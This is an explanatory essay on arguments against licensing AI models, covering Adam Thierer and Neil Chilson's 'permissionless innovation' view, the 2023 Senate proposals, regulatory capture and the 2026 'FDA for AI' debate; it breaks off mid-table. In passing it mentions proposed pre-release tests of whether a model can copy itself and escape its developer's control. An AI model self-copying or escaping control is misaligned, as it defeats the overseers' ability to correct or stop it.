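# The free-market case against AI licensing: Adam Thierer, Neil Chilson and "Mother, may I" regulation

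## Permissionless innovation and the meaning of "Mother, may I"

Under AI licensing, developers may not train or release an AI model until a government body approves it. Licensing proposals reached the US Senate in 2023, and the American policy analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson have been among their most consistent opponents. They argue that people should be free to build and sell new technology without asking permission first, and that the law should deal with harms as they appear. Thierer calls this default "permissionless innovation". He calls the alternative, in which inventors must wait for official approval, "Mother, may I?", after the children's game.

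Thierer has spent his career in think tanks, starting at the Adam Smith Institute in 1991. His Mercatus Center staff biography, *Adam Thierer*, lists earlier posts at the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and the Progress & Freedom Foundation. He worked at Mercatus, a research centre at George Mason University, from 2010 to 2022, then moved to the R Street Institute in Washington. Chilson is a lawyer with a master's degree in computer science. According to his Abundance Institute biography, he practised telecommunications law, joined the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer-protection and competition agency) in 2014 and became its chief technologist. In 2023, when the licensing debate opened, he was a senior research fellow at the Center for Growth and Opportunity. He later became head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute.

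Others tend to call this camp libertarian. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025), for instance, contrasted the "technolibertarians" who champion permissionless innovation with the social conservatives in Donald Trump's coalition. Thierer, Chilson and their institutions use other terms. Mercatus describes itself as a source of "market-oriented ideas". According to his biography, Chilson aims for a climate in which emerging technologies can thrive and widen human prosperity. Thierer said in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* that permissionless innovation "is just about freedom".

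### The game and the phrase

In the children's game "Mother, may I", one player, the mother, stands at the far end of a room with her back to the others. They can move only with her permission, so they take turns asking questions such as "Mother, may I take five steps forward?" She can agree or name a different move, as she likes, and the child has to make that move even if it leads away from her. The first child to reach her wins and becomes the next mother.

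The legal scholar Mark Lemley was writing about a "Mother, may I?" regulatory regime before Thierer's book on the subject came out. Lemley (2013) argued that a competitive market cannot exist under such a regime, whether the gatekeepers are public or private. He worried mainly that intellectual property law was giving copyright and patent owners a say over who could enter a market.

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) used "Mother, may I" to criticize the state's "bureaucratic schemes" of a "permissioned" kind. He used the phrase again in *Bucking the 'mother, may I?' mentality*, an R Street Institute opinion piece announcing the book. He was then thinking of drones, driverless cars, 3-D printing and household devices connected to the internet.

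He applied the argument to AI within months, though at first in different words. In September 2014 he replied to the lawyer John Frank Weaver, who had proposed early and frequent AI legislation, and the law professor Ryan Calo, who had proposed a Federal Robotics Commission. His reply, the Technology Liberation Front's *Problems with Precautionary Principle-Minded Tech Regulation and a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), already contained most of what he would say about licensing nine years later. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017) then recommended permissionless innovation as the general policy for AI.

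Chilson and Thierer were applying the image of permission to AI by the end of 2022 at the latest. In the Federalist Society's *The Coming Onslaught of Algorithmic Fairness Regulations*, they attacked proposals for the formal certification of AI systems as a "permission slip approach", under which officials would decide what could enter the market and what had to leave it. Thierer (2022), a running list of his AI writing, dates that paper to 2 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The phrase "Mother, may I" itself is used about AI in the R Street interview, though earlier uses may well exist. The interview is undated but mentions 820 pending AI bills, which suggests early 2025. Either way, Thierer had formed his objection before anyone proposed licensing the models in the current debate, which is evidence of his consistency but also means that he did not develop the objection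 with those models in mind.

### Two defaults and the exceptions

The revised edition of *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016) opens with what Thierer calls the permission question, which is whether the creators of a new technology must get approval from public officials before they develop and deploy it. He gives two answers, which differ in who carries the burden of proof. Under permissionless innovation, experiments with new technologies and business models "should generally be permitted by default", and anyone who wants to stop one must first make a compelling case that it will bring serious harm. Under the precautionary principle, officials curtail or forbid an innovation until its developers "can prove that they will not cause any harm".

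The term "permissionless innovation" was in use before Thierer based a book on it. He credits Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, with using the idea to explain the network's economic success. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Does "Permissionless Innovation" Even Mean Anything?* (2017), he traced the attitude further back, to the computer scientist Grace Hopper's remark that asking forgiveness is easier than getting permission, though he conceded that she was probably not talking about government in particular.

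Thierer defends the permissive default by arguing that engineers find most faults by putting a product to use, watching it fail and fixing it. A rule that forbids use until the product is safe therefore stops them from learning how to make it safe. He takes this argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who called the precautionary method "trial without error". Thierer also argues that officials consider the victims of a bad product, who are visible, but overlook the people a forbidden product would have helped, because nobody can identify them. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), published by the Technology Liberation Front, he applied both arguments to AI and added that rules written in advance can miss harms that nobody foresaw.

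Thierer describes a strict version of the precautionary principle. The best-known statement of the principle, drafted at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in 1998, includes a milder sentence, which Thierer quotes: where an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect. A labelling rule could satisfy that. Lawmakers have, however, tried to apply the principle to AI, in one case in its strict form. The European Parliament resolved in 2017 that AI and robotics research should follow the principle, as ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records. A Hawaii bill, criticised in Reason magazine's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, would have written the strict form into state AI law, with the burden of proof on the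 innovator.

Thierer does not want the permissive default everywhere. He accepts that governments restrict uranium and bazookas, and in 2022 he wrote that precaution is the right default for autonomous weapons and perhaps for some police uses of algorithmic profiling. In his 2016 book, he argues that precaution may make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but generally does not when the harm is improbable, psychological, distant, reversible or mundane. Even for the more serious harms, he wants a cost-benefit analysis before the government acts.

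Thierer has not been consistent about how the items on that list combine, which matters a great deal for AI. In the R Street interview he joined them with "and", so a harm would have to meet every condition. In the 2022 essay he joined them with "or", and added harms "directly threatening to life and limb". Someone might fear that a future model will help an amateur make a biological weapon. The harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, but nobody can show that it is immediate or highly probable. This fear fails Thierer's test if the conditions are joined with "and", so the model goes on sale, but it passes if they are joined with "or", which makes precaution legitimate by his own standard.

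### Where licensing sits among the tools of regulation

Lawyers distinguish ex post rules, which apply after a product has caused harm, from ex ante rules, which apply before its release. Thierer prefers ex post rules. But there are several steps between a lawsuit after the harm and an outright ban, and licensing is one of the closest to a ban.

| Tool | What it asks of the developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
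| Liability | Nothing in advance, but payment if the product does harm | A product-liability suit after a driverless-car crash |
| Disclosure | Publish specified facts about the product | A "nutrition label" for an algorithm |
| Registration | Tell an agency that the product exists | The US aviation regulator's register of drones |
| Audit | Have the product checked against a standard | A bias audit of hiring software |
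| Licence | Wait until an official approves | A radio station's broadcasting licence |
| Ban | Do not proceed at all | The old rule against commercial use of the internet's forerunner |

"Mother, may I" properly describes licensing. A developer who must publish a label or register a product doesn't need anyone's consent to go ahead. But other requirements can easily become licences. An audit becomes one once the law forbids selling a product that hasn't passed, and so does a register once its keeper may refuse an entry.

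Partly for that reason, Thierer and Chilson also distrust measures in the middle of the scale. Their June 2023 essay for the R Street Institute, *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, also discussed mandatory audits, labels and wider liability for developers, and called the mixture a recipe for "technological stagnation". Thierer (2025) asked Congress to stop the states from requiring AI audits and impact assessments. In the same testimony, he accepted a federal role in overseeing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, should oversee their safety and security, and that Congress could give it more authority to do so.

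Thierer's position on liability is less settled than his praise of ex post remedies suggests. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 telecommunications law, shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Thierer told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that Congress should ideally extend that protection to new AI systems. Each immunity Congress adds weakens a regime that relies on courts to deal with harm afterwards, and a skeptic of permissionless innovation could fairly ask him how much liability he would leave in place.

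### The precedent of the 1990s

The history Thierer relies on begins with a US government ban, in force until about 1990, on commercial use of the internet and its forerunner, the ARPAnet. MIT warned students in a 1982 handbook that sending electronic mail over the network for profit was "both anti-social and illegal". Thierer thinks the officials behind the rule meant well but could not imagine what they were preventing.

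Washington then opened the network to business and, in his telling, repeatedly chose to leave it alone. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996. In 1997 the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which declared that "the private sector should lead" and that the internet should not become a regulated industry. In 1998 Congress blocked discriminatory taxes on the internet. Companies never needed a federal licence to open a website, a search engine or an online shop.

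Thierer contrasts the internet with radio, television and the telephone, which developed under what he calls "regulatory permissioning". He blames that system for how little those industries changed for decades. In a 2016 interview with Reason, he asked how many of the big internet firms would exist if their founders had first needed a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting. He had made a similar argument in 2014, when he asked whether America had needed a "Federal Computer Commission" to lead in computing. In 2025 he told Congress that the country would have lost its lead if a "California Computer Commission" had licensed the industry.

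Websites did not need licences, but it is harder to establish that this is why they flourished. Thierer's main evidence is a comparison with Europe, which he says chose heavier rules. In his 2024 testimony he counted 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies as American. But the United States also had a single large market, plentiful venture capital and a publicly funded network, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of having no licences. Broadcasting licences also had a technical purpose that does not apply to websites, because stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. One of his favourite examples is wrong. He has written that Apple needed no permit for the first iPhone, but the phone is a radio transmitter, so Apple needed the FCC's authorisation before selling it.

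Still, the precedent explains why the two men see an AI licence as a break with a policy that worked, while its advocates see an ordinary safety rule. They make five objections to licensing. Approval takes time, and developers learn nothing from users while they wait. An agency that decides who may enter a market tends to protect the firms already in it, which economists call regulatory capture. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses from medicine to warfare, and no single regulator could have the expertise to judge them all. Software is easy to copy and runs on computers everywhere, so the government could enforce a licence only by watching who has computing power and what they do with it. And because AI models produce and convey information, requiring a licence to release one comes close to requiring a licence to speak.

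## The 2023 licensing proposals and the charge that they favour incumbents

The best-known proposal for an AI licence came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would change if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman said he wanted Congress to set up an agency that would license AI projects above a set level of capability and could revoke those licences (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The agency would enforce safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Outside experts would audit the results.

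Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he did not want licences for what models could do in 2023, only for the far more powerful systems he expected later. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the law should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and change. He thought the easiest threshold for requiring a licence would be the amount of computing power used in training, although the figure would have to change as methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as help someone create a new biological agent.

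On 8 September, the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, announced their own plan (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). The plan was a short outline, reproduced in the legislative archive AGORA (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023), but it went further than Altman's proposal. It covered companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and companies whose models are used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition. These companies would have to register with a new independent oversight body and, to hold a licence, maintain programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. GPT-4 was already on sale, so the plan covered existing systems as well as more powerful future ones. It contained no exemption for small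 firms.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July between the hearing and the outline, made the fullest argument for licences. It proposed that a developer might need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. The two dozen contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper notes that not all of them endorse all of it. The paper reserved licences for the riskiest activities, where other regulation looks inadequate, and said that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers too much. It explicitly left open which agency should issue the licences.

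Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for regulating frontier models before release. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models also spread through theft, leaks, copying and publication, and nobody can then recall them. A penalty imposed after the harm would come too late. Because of the danger of theft, they also considered a licence for development, which could require a company to secure its model before training begins. They compared this with the special certificate that the United States requires before anyone may test an experimental aircraft.

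### One agency for a general-purpose technology

Thierer and Chilson published their reply, "The Problem with AI Licensing", before either of these documents existed. Technology Liberation Front's *New Report Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk* (2023) dates it to 5 June, less than three weeks after the Senate hearing. They were therefore arguing against the agency that Altman and several senators had discussed at the hearing.

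They begin from the premise that Congress gains from delegating a subject to a specialised agency when the subject needs expertise that is hard to find elsewhere. In the R Street Institute essay, they accept that AI has a common core of technical knowledge, but argue that a regulator mostly has to judge uses, and that the risks of AI in transport or policing have little to do with its risks in music or gaming. The people who understand those fields already work in dozens of agencies. A regulator with power over every use of AI would have to duplicate all those agencies, and would become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy.

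So they would leave AI to existing agencies. The regulators of road vehicles, medicines and consumer products can already take unsafe products off the market, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive ones. Officials would assess each use of AI separately and ask whether customers, reputation, private codes of conduct and current law already control its risks. If a serious gap remained, Congress would first consider strengthening the agency that knows the industry. IBM's witness at the hearing, Christina Montgomery, largely agreed and asked for rules on particular uses of AI. Senator Christopher Coons objected that existing agencies lack money and many of the legal powers they would need.

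The argument about expertise works better against Blumenthal and Hawley, whose oversight body would have had to judge both facial recognition and GPT-4, than against Anderljung and colleagues. Their licensing authority would need to know how to test a model for a few dangerous abilities and how to prevent its theft, which is close to the common technical core that Thierer and Chilson concede. It is also unclear which existing agency would deal with a chatbot that can explain how to make a pathogen, because the danger exists before anyone puts the model to a use that falls under a particular regulator. In 2025 Thierer accepted a federal body to oversee the safety of frontier models, which suggests that he came to see some merit in these objections.

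### Capture and rivals' costs

Thierer and Chilson also argue that all agencies tend towards regulatory capture. They think the risk is highest where an agency makes rules for one industry, because its officials and the established firms both want to avoid disruption. Incumbents who help to write the first rules can also raise their rivals' costs. Thierer and Chilson were suspicious of how friendly the May hearing was. Senator Dick Durbin had called it "historic" that technology companies were asking Congress for regulation.

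People who wanted licences had the same worry. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman and favoured a safety review before release, warned of rules so heavy "that only the big players can do it". Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of those they oversee, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Four months later he still endorsed an oversight body, with conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, and kept the right to sue. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator is competent. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers and a waiting period before former officials may work for the companies they regulated.

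Suppose that a licence costs every applicant, large or small, 10 million dollars in testing, lawyers and staff.

| Invented firm | Annual budget | Share of budget, no exemption | Share of budget, firms below $100 million exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| Medium | $100 million | 10% | 10% |
| Small | $20 million | 50% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the small firm probably gives up. The large firm also pays 10 million dollars, but if its rival's customers then bring it 15 million in extra profit, it is 5 million better off than it was with no licence. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs", and the large firm can benefit from it without bribing anyone or even asking for the rule.

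The exemption removes the small firm's burden, roughly as Altman proposed when he asked Congress to spare startups. It does nothing for the medium firm, which still pays ten times the large firm's share. It also penalizes growth, since a company that expands its budget from 99 to 100 million dollars faces a new 10 million dollar bill.

Critics of licensing have further reasons to distrust thresholds. If the law sets the threshold in computing power, more developers will cross it as training gets cheaper or companies train larger models. Exempting developers below the threshold may also fail to protect small companies, which often build on open models released by larger developers that would need a licence. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly, for example by not open-sourcing it until that seems safe enough. A regulator who insisted on this could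 leave an exempt company without a model to build on. Thierer and Chilson predicted that a new agency would constrain open-source models in favour of today's leaders.

Defenders of licensing cannot solve the problem by exempting every small firm, because a small firm's model can also be dangerous. Altman warned Senator Peter Welch that a smaller model could still do great harm. But the figures overstate the effect on developers of the most advanced models. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that few companies could train such models "just because of the resources required". A firm with 20 million dollars was not going to build one, with or without a licence. The capture argument is strongest against a rule like the Blumenthal-Hawley outline, which would reach ordinary developers, and weaker against one that applies only to companies already spending hundreds of millions on chips.

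The argument also counts against Thierer and Chilson's own alternative. The agencies they would rely on for medicines and road vehicles are industry-specific regulators, the type they describe as most prone to capture. They could answer that these agencies already exist and that a new one adds a new risk, but assigning AI to an existing agency would not remove the risk of capture.

### What the companies did next

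Large AI companies have not consistently supported licensing, which one would expect them to do if licences protected them. IBM, an incumbent, opposed a new agency from the start, although Montgomery conceded that some AI tools might need a licence. OpenAI's support did not last. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act at about the time Altman was calling for regulation in Washington. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes Altman as going from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision in fifteen months. The timing fits OpenAI's opposition in August 2024 to a California bill on frontier models, which the company said was a matter for federal law.

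By May 2025 Altman was reportedly telling the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. His 2023 caveats do not fully reconcile this with his earlier support for licensing, because he had wanted licences for later, more powerful models, and models had become more powerful by 2025.

Altman's reversal counts against the simplest version of the capture story, in which he wanted a licence to shut out competitors, because a company with that plan had every reason to stick to it. But the reversal does not prove that he was sincere in 2023. A licence may have looked attractive when strict regulation seemed likely and OpenAI could hope to shape it, and unattractive once officials in Washington had lost interest in regulating. He may also have changed his mind about the risks, or about China. His public statements are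 consistent with all of these explanations. The economic argument does not depend on his motives, since a rule can protect incumbents that opposed it, and a self-interested proposal can still be good policy.

Research on how AI companies influence policy points to a different danger from the one Thierer and Chilson stress. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of regulatory capture. The experts most often named agenda-setting as the industry's means of influence, followed by direct advocacy and influence over academic research. They worried most that the industry would bring about weak regulation, badly aimed regulation or none. The study recorded opinions and did not measure what lobbying achieved. But if the experts are right, refusing to create an agency does not prevent capture, because the companies may prefer to have no agency at all.

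Chilson returned to the subject in congressional testimony in 2025, arguing that AI was already a competitive industry and that regulation was the greater threat to new entrants. The market's strength suggests that there is something to lose, but it does not show how much licensing would take away, because no American AI developer had ever needed a licence.

### Watching the computers

Thierer also raises an objection that does not appear in the joint essay. To enforce a ban on unlicensed training, a government has to find out who is training models. R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, an extract from TIME, reports his view that this would take "Orwellian" levels of surveillance and his doubt that China would follow the same rules.

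In June 2023 he gave his reasons at length in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer 2023), where he contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. Uranium and centrifuges are rare, hard to handle and limited in their uses, so inspectors can track them. Code is intangible, and researchers can do AI work at home on ordinary computers. A state that wanted to control all AI work would have to monitor a great deal of innocent activity, and could use the same powers to repress its citizens. But he was arguing against a worldwide system of preventive policing discussed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which is much broader than an American licence for a handful of companies.

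The two sides met at a Brookings panel that September, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Thierer said that AI policy was threatening to become "an all-out war on computation". Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who had contributed to the Anderljung paper, described a more modest plan in which the largest models would go on a national register, and licences would follow once officials understood what to require. Data centres and other large suppliers of computing power might register too, and perhaps disclose any use above a certain level. Thierer could fairly call this register a licence in all but name, because nobody could sell or use an unregistered frontier model, and the government could cancel a registration if the developer supplied forbidden customers.

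Congressman Ted Lieu, who spoke before the panel, doubted that a register would tell the government much, because so few companies could train such models. He said ChatGPT relied on 25,000 Nvidia chips and joked that the power they used "can be seen from space". His remark also weakens the surveillance objection, because if frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in a few enormous buildings, officials can inspect those buildings without monitoring people's laptops.

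That answer holds only while dangerous models remain expensive to train. If better methods let a small group match last year's frontier models on modest hardware, the government must either lower its threshold and monitor many more computers, or accept that some dangerous models will go unlicensed. Lowering the threshold could lead to the regime Thierer called "Orwellian", but enforcing a frontier licence in 2023 did not require one. His point about China is separate. He told the panel that China had 227 of the world's 500 leading supercomputers, and an American licence would not bind the people who run them.

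### Critics who were not libertarians

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, argued in a June 2023 essay, published the same month that Thierer and Chilson came out against licensing, that it was neither feasible nor effective. They expected the cost of building capable models to keep falling, so a licence would restrain only law-abiding developers. They also feared that licensing would concentrate the technology in a few companies, and that a flaw in one company's model would then affect everyone who depended on it. They preferred to strengthen defences where attacks happen, for instance in computer security.

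Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC under Barack Obama, also warned that month that licences would reinforce the position of the companies that already led the field. Yet he wanted a new federal regulator to identify risks, develop codes of conduct with the industry and enforce them. Thierer and Chilson treat the licence and the agency as a package, but Wheeler's position shows that one can oppose licensing because it favours incumbents and still want the agency.

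### The 2025 evaluation bill

The Blumenthal-Hawley outline did not become law. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, it would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems for testing before deployment and penalize those who refuse. The tests would assess whether people could turn a system into a weapon and whether its developers could lose control of it. The Department of Energy would collect the evidence and use it to advise on future regulation.

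The bill requires AI systems to be tested, but this amounts to licensing only if officials can hold back a system over its results. The bill also avoids some of the objections raised in 2023, because it creates no regulator for all uses of AI and gives the work to an existing department with long experience of dangerous technology. The difficulty for Thierer and Chilson would be that the evidence from testing could lead to the approval system they oppose.

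The bill had not become law by the summer of 2026, when the government wanted to act against a frontier model over a cybersecurity risk. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in The Next Web (2026) that officials found they had "only one regulatory tool", an export control.

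## The comparison with drug approval

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of President Trump's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House was studying an executive order on new AI models. Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026) reported that, under the order, models that might create security vulnerabilities would reach the public only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. According to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), the plan was a response to models like Mythos, which the AI company Anthropic had held back from the public in April because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

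The White House partly retreated the same day. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI (Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026). She also reportedly played down Hassett's comments inside the administration (Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). The executive order that followed ruled out mandatory licensing. In July the departing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said, "There will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*).

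The comparison was much older than Hassett's interview. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" in the 2010s, Gary Marcus asked the Senate for something similar in May 2023, and Thierer and Chilson attacked the idea in their joint essay the following month. In 2026 the comparison came for the first time from a Republican White House, which had promised to leave AI alone.

### The "invisible graveyard"

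Chilson and Thierer answered Hassett in Chilson's newsletter with *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026). They begin with beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. They say the FDA approved the first one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. They cite expert estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year, and broader estimates that FDA delay causes tens of thousands of deaths per decade.

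Chilson and Thierer attribute the delays to a bias that Thierer had long complained of. The FDA gets blamed for a harmful drug, but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting for a good one. They also cite the slow approval of COVID tests and the years in which the FDA stopped companies from giving customers health information from genetic tests. The genetic tests are their closest example to AI, because the FDA was holding back information rather than a chemical.

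The blame argument needs qualifying because, as one of their own examples shows, the victims of delay are sometimes visible. In 1988 more than a thousand AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental drugs, and the FDA later created faster routes to approval. AI developers are even more visible, and they have lobbyists. An official who delayed a frontier model for six months would hear regularly from the company, but perhaps never from the patient whose diagnosis the model would have improved.

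They also argue that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, whereas AI models "often come and go in just 10-15 months". But the first figure covers a drug's entire development, most of which goes on research and clinical trials, while the second is a model's life on the market. The FDA aims to decide on most finished applications within about a year. Still, a three-month review would use up 20 to 30 percent of a model's market life, so a weaker version of the objection holds.

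Chilson and Thierer also argue that a drug has a specific use while a model has countless uses, most of them harmless, so holding back a model holds back all those uses. They say small developers would suffer most because "paperwork favors the powerful", which repeats the capture argument of 2023. They would accept some government involvement, in the form of voluntary testing, common standards, shared information about threats and early access to powerful models for people who defend computer networks.

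### Counting the lives

Their figures for drug delay probably go back to research from the 1970s and 1980s on what critics called the "drug lag". William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, found that new drugs tended to reach patients in Britain earlier than in the United States. He estimated that a single beta blocker, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Safer beta blockers offered similar benefits, so the delay probably did lead to deaths, but it also protected Americans from a dangerous drug. Patients with angina could already get propranolol before 1978, because American doctors may prescribe a drug for uses that the FDA has not approved.

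In the Cato Journal in 1985, Dale Gieringer estimated that FDA delay led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade, while the FDA's extra strictness compared with other countries prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. His highest estimate of deaths from delay is almost six times his lowest, which shows how much the result depends on assumptions about how many people a missing drug would have saved. Most of the other countries reviewed drugs too, so his comparison suggests that the FDA was too strict, but it doesn't show what would happen with no review at all.

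Later work studied the effects of a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. Approvals then became faster. The economist Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved at least 140,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to drugs that the FDA later withdrew. In the same year, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before their new review deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed their data.

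Philipson (2026) has since made a much larger claim in *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation*, citing a study that estimates that speeding up the development of medical products by one to six years would be worth between 10 and 49 trillion dollars. He wants the FDA to streamline its evaluation of whether drugs work. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to AI, because Hassett was talking about proof that a model is safe, and nobody in the White House proposed that developers should also have to prove it useful.

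The best-known case of drug approval preventing harm is that of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children around the world. Very few of those children were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug. She did not know about the birth defects when she first refused, but the delay gave doctors abroad time to discover them. The United States usually couldn't learn from other countries' experience in this way when reviewing frontier models, because it would be reviewing them before anyone else had them.

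Counting deaths leaves out the knowledge that drug approval produces, which is the subject of AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Before the FDA, much of the drug industry sold remedies that neither sellers nor customers understood. Companies began to find out how drugs worked because they could not sell them without evidence. On this view, AI badly needs the same kind of knowledge, because developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does. AI Now would also require proof that AI products work, which it thinks policymakers have neglected.

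But AI Now concedes that regulatory hurdles hinder competition between drug companies, that officials move back and forth between the FDA and the industry, and that the fees make the agency answerable to the companies it reviews. It also takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It argues that FDA-style review fits particular applications best, because a regulator can test whether a product does a particular job. For a general-purpose model, nobody can list the possible harms in advance. Thierer and Chilson made much the same point in 2023 when they argued for regulating uses.

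### Weighing delay against harm

Review is worth its cost if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the benefit that people lose by waiting. The expected harm prevented is the chance that a model would do harm, times the chance that review would prevent the harm, times the size of the harm. Suppose that a new model would bring its users $1 billion of benefit a month, and that review takes three months and has a 50% chance of preventing the harm. The wait costs $3 billion. If the harm would cost $1 trillion, reviewing a dangerous model would avert $500 billion on average, so review is worth its cost if the chance of harm is above 0.6% ($3 billion divided by $500 billion). If the harm would cost only $10 billion, the chance has to be above 60%.

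All the figures in this table are invented. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Chance of harm needed, $1 trillion harm | Chance of harm needed, $10 billion harm |
|---|---|---|
| Three months' delay, $1 billion a month, 50% prevention | 0.6% | 60% |
| One month's delay | 0.2% | 20% |
| Twelve months' delay | 2.4% | Review never pays |
| 10% prevention | 3% | Review never pays |
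| $10 billion of benefit a month | 6% | Review never pays |

Chilson and Thierer dispute how much would be lost by waiting. They think approval would take a long time and that a delayed model could slow progress across the whole economy, which would put the monthly benefit far above 1 billion dollars. But people can keep using the previous model while they wait, so they lose only what the new one adds. Developers can also train the next model while officials review the current one. The loss would be largest for a model that could do something important for the first time, and reviewers would also know least about such a model.

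Whether licensing would prevent harm is also disputed. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, doubts that a government could certify a model as safe when developers with full access to their own models can't eliminate even ordinary errors. He argues that a certificate would at best reduce some risks while giving people a false sense of security. He would rely on lawsuits and on companies' desire to protect their reputations, and notes that Anthropic held Mythos back without a government order. But if nobody can tell whether a model is safe, Anthropic can't reliably tell either, and lawsuits come after the damage.

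Defenders of licensing rely mainly on the size of the harm and on Anderljung and colleagues' point that nobody can recall a model once it has spread. If the harm is large enough, even a small chance of it will justify a short delay. This is a problem for the stricter version of Thierer's test for precaution, which requires both a high probability of harm and a cost-benefit analysis. In the first row of the table, a cost-benefit analysis supports review even though the harm has only a 1% chance of happening.

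He could fairly object that nobody knows whether the true chance is 1% or 0.01%, and that anyone can justify any rule by imagining a big enough disaster. The calculation shows what the two sides would have to find out, but for the rarest and worst harms they have no track record to learn it from.

### What approval regulation needs

Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and his Harvard colleague Carson Ezell have made the fullest study of whether the drug model would work for AI. *An FDA for AI?* (2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a company to test a product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Companies follow the testing rules because they can't sell without the regulator's consent, and the regulator can make a sensible decision because it has the test results. Testing accounts for most of the cost, so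 reading applications faster would remove only part of the burden.

The system works for drugs because several conditions hold, and Carpenter and Ezell ask whether they hold for frontier AI.

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A molecule | A model that others can retrain or build into new software |
| Identifiable firms | Sponsors that file with the FDA | A few known developers, but many firms that adapt and deploy models |
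| Measurable risks | Known harms, such as liver damage, with statistics from trials | Harms that nobody may have imagined, with few agreed warning signs |
| Observable testing | Registered trials with outside experts | Tests inside companies that guard their secrets |
| Observable development | Insurers and doctors who avoid unapproved drugs | Large training runs that use a lot of computing power, but also small modifications and foreign projects |

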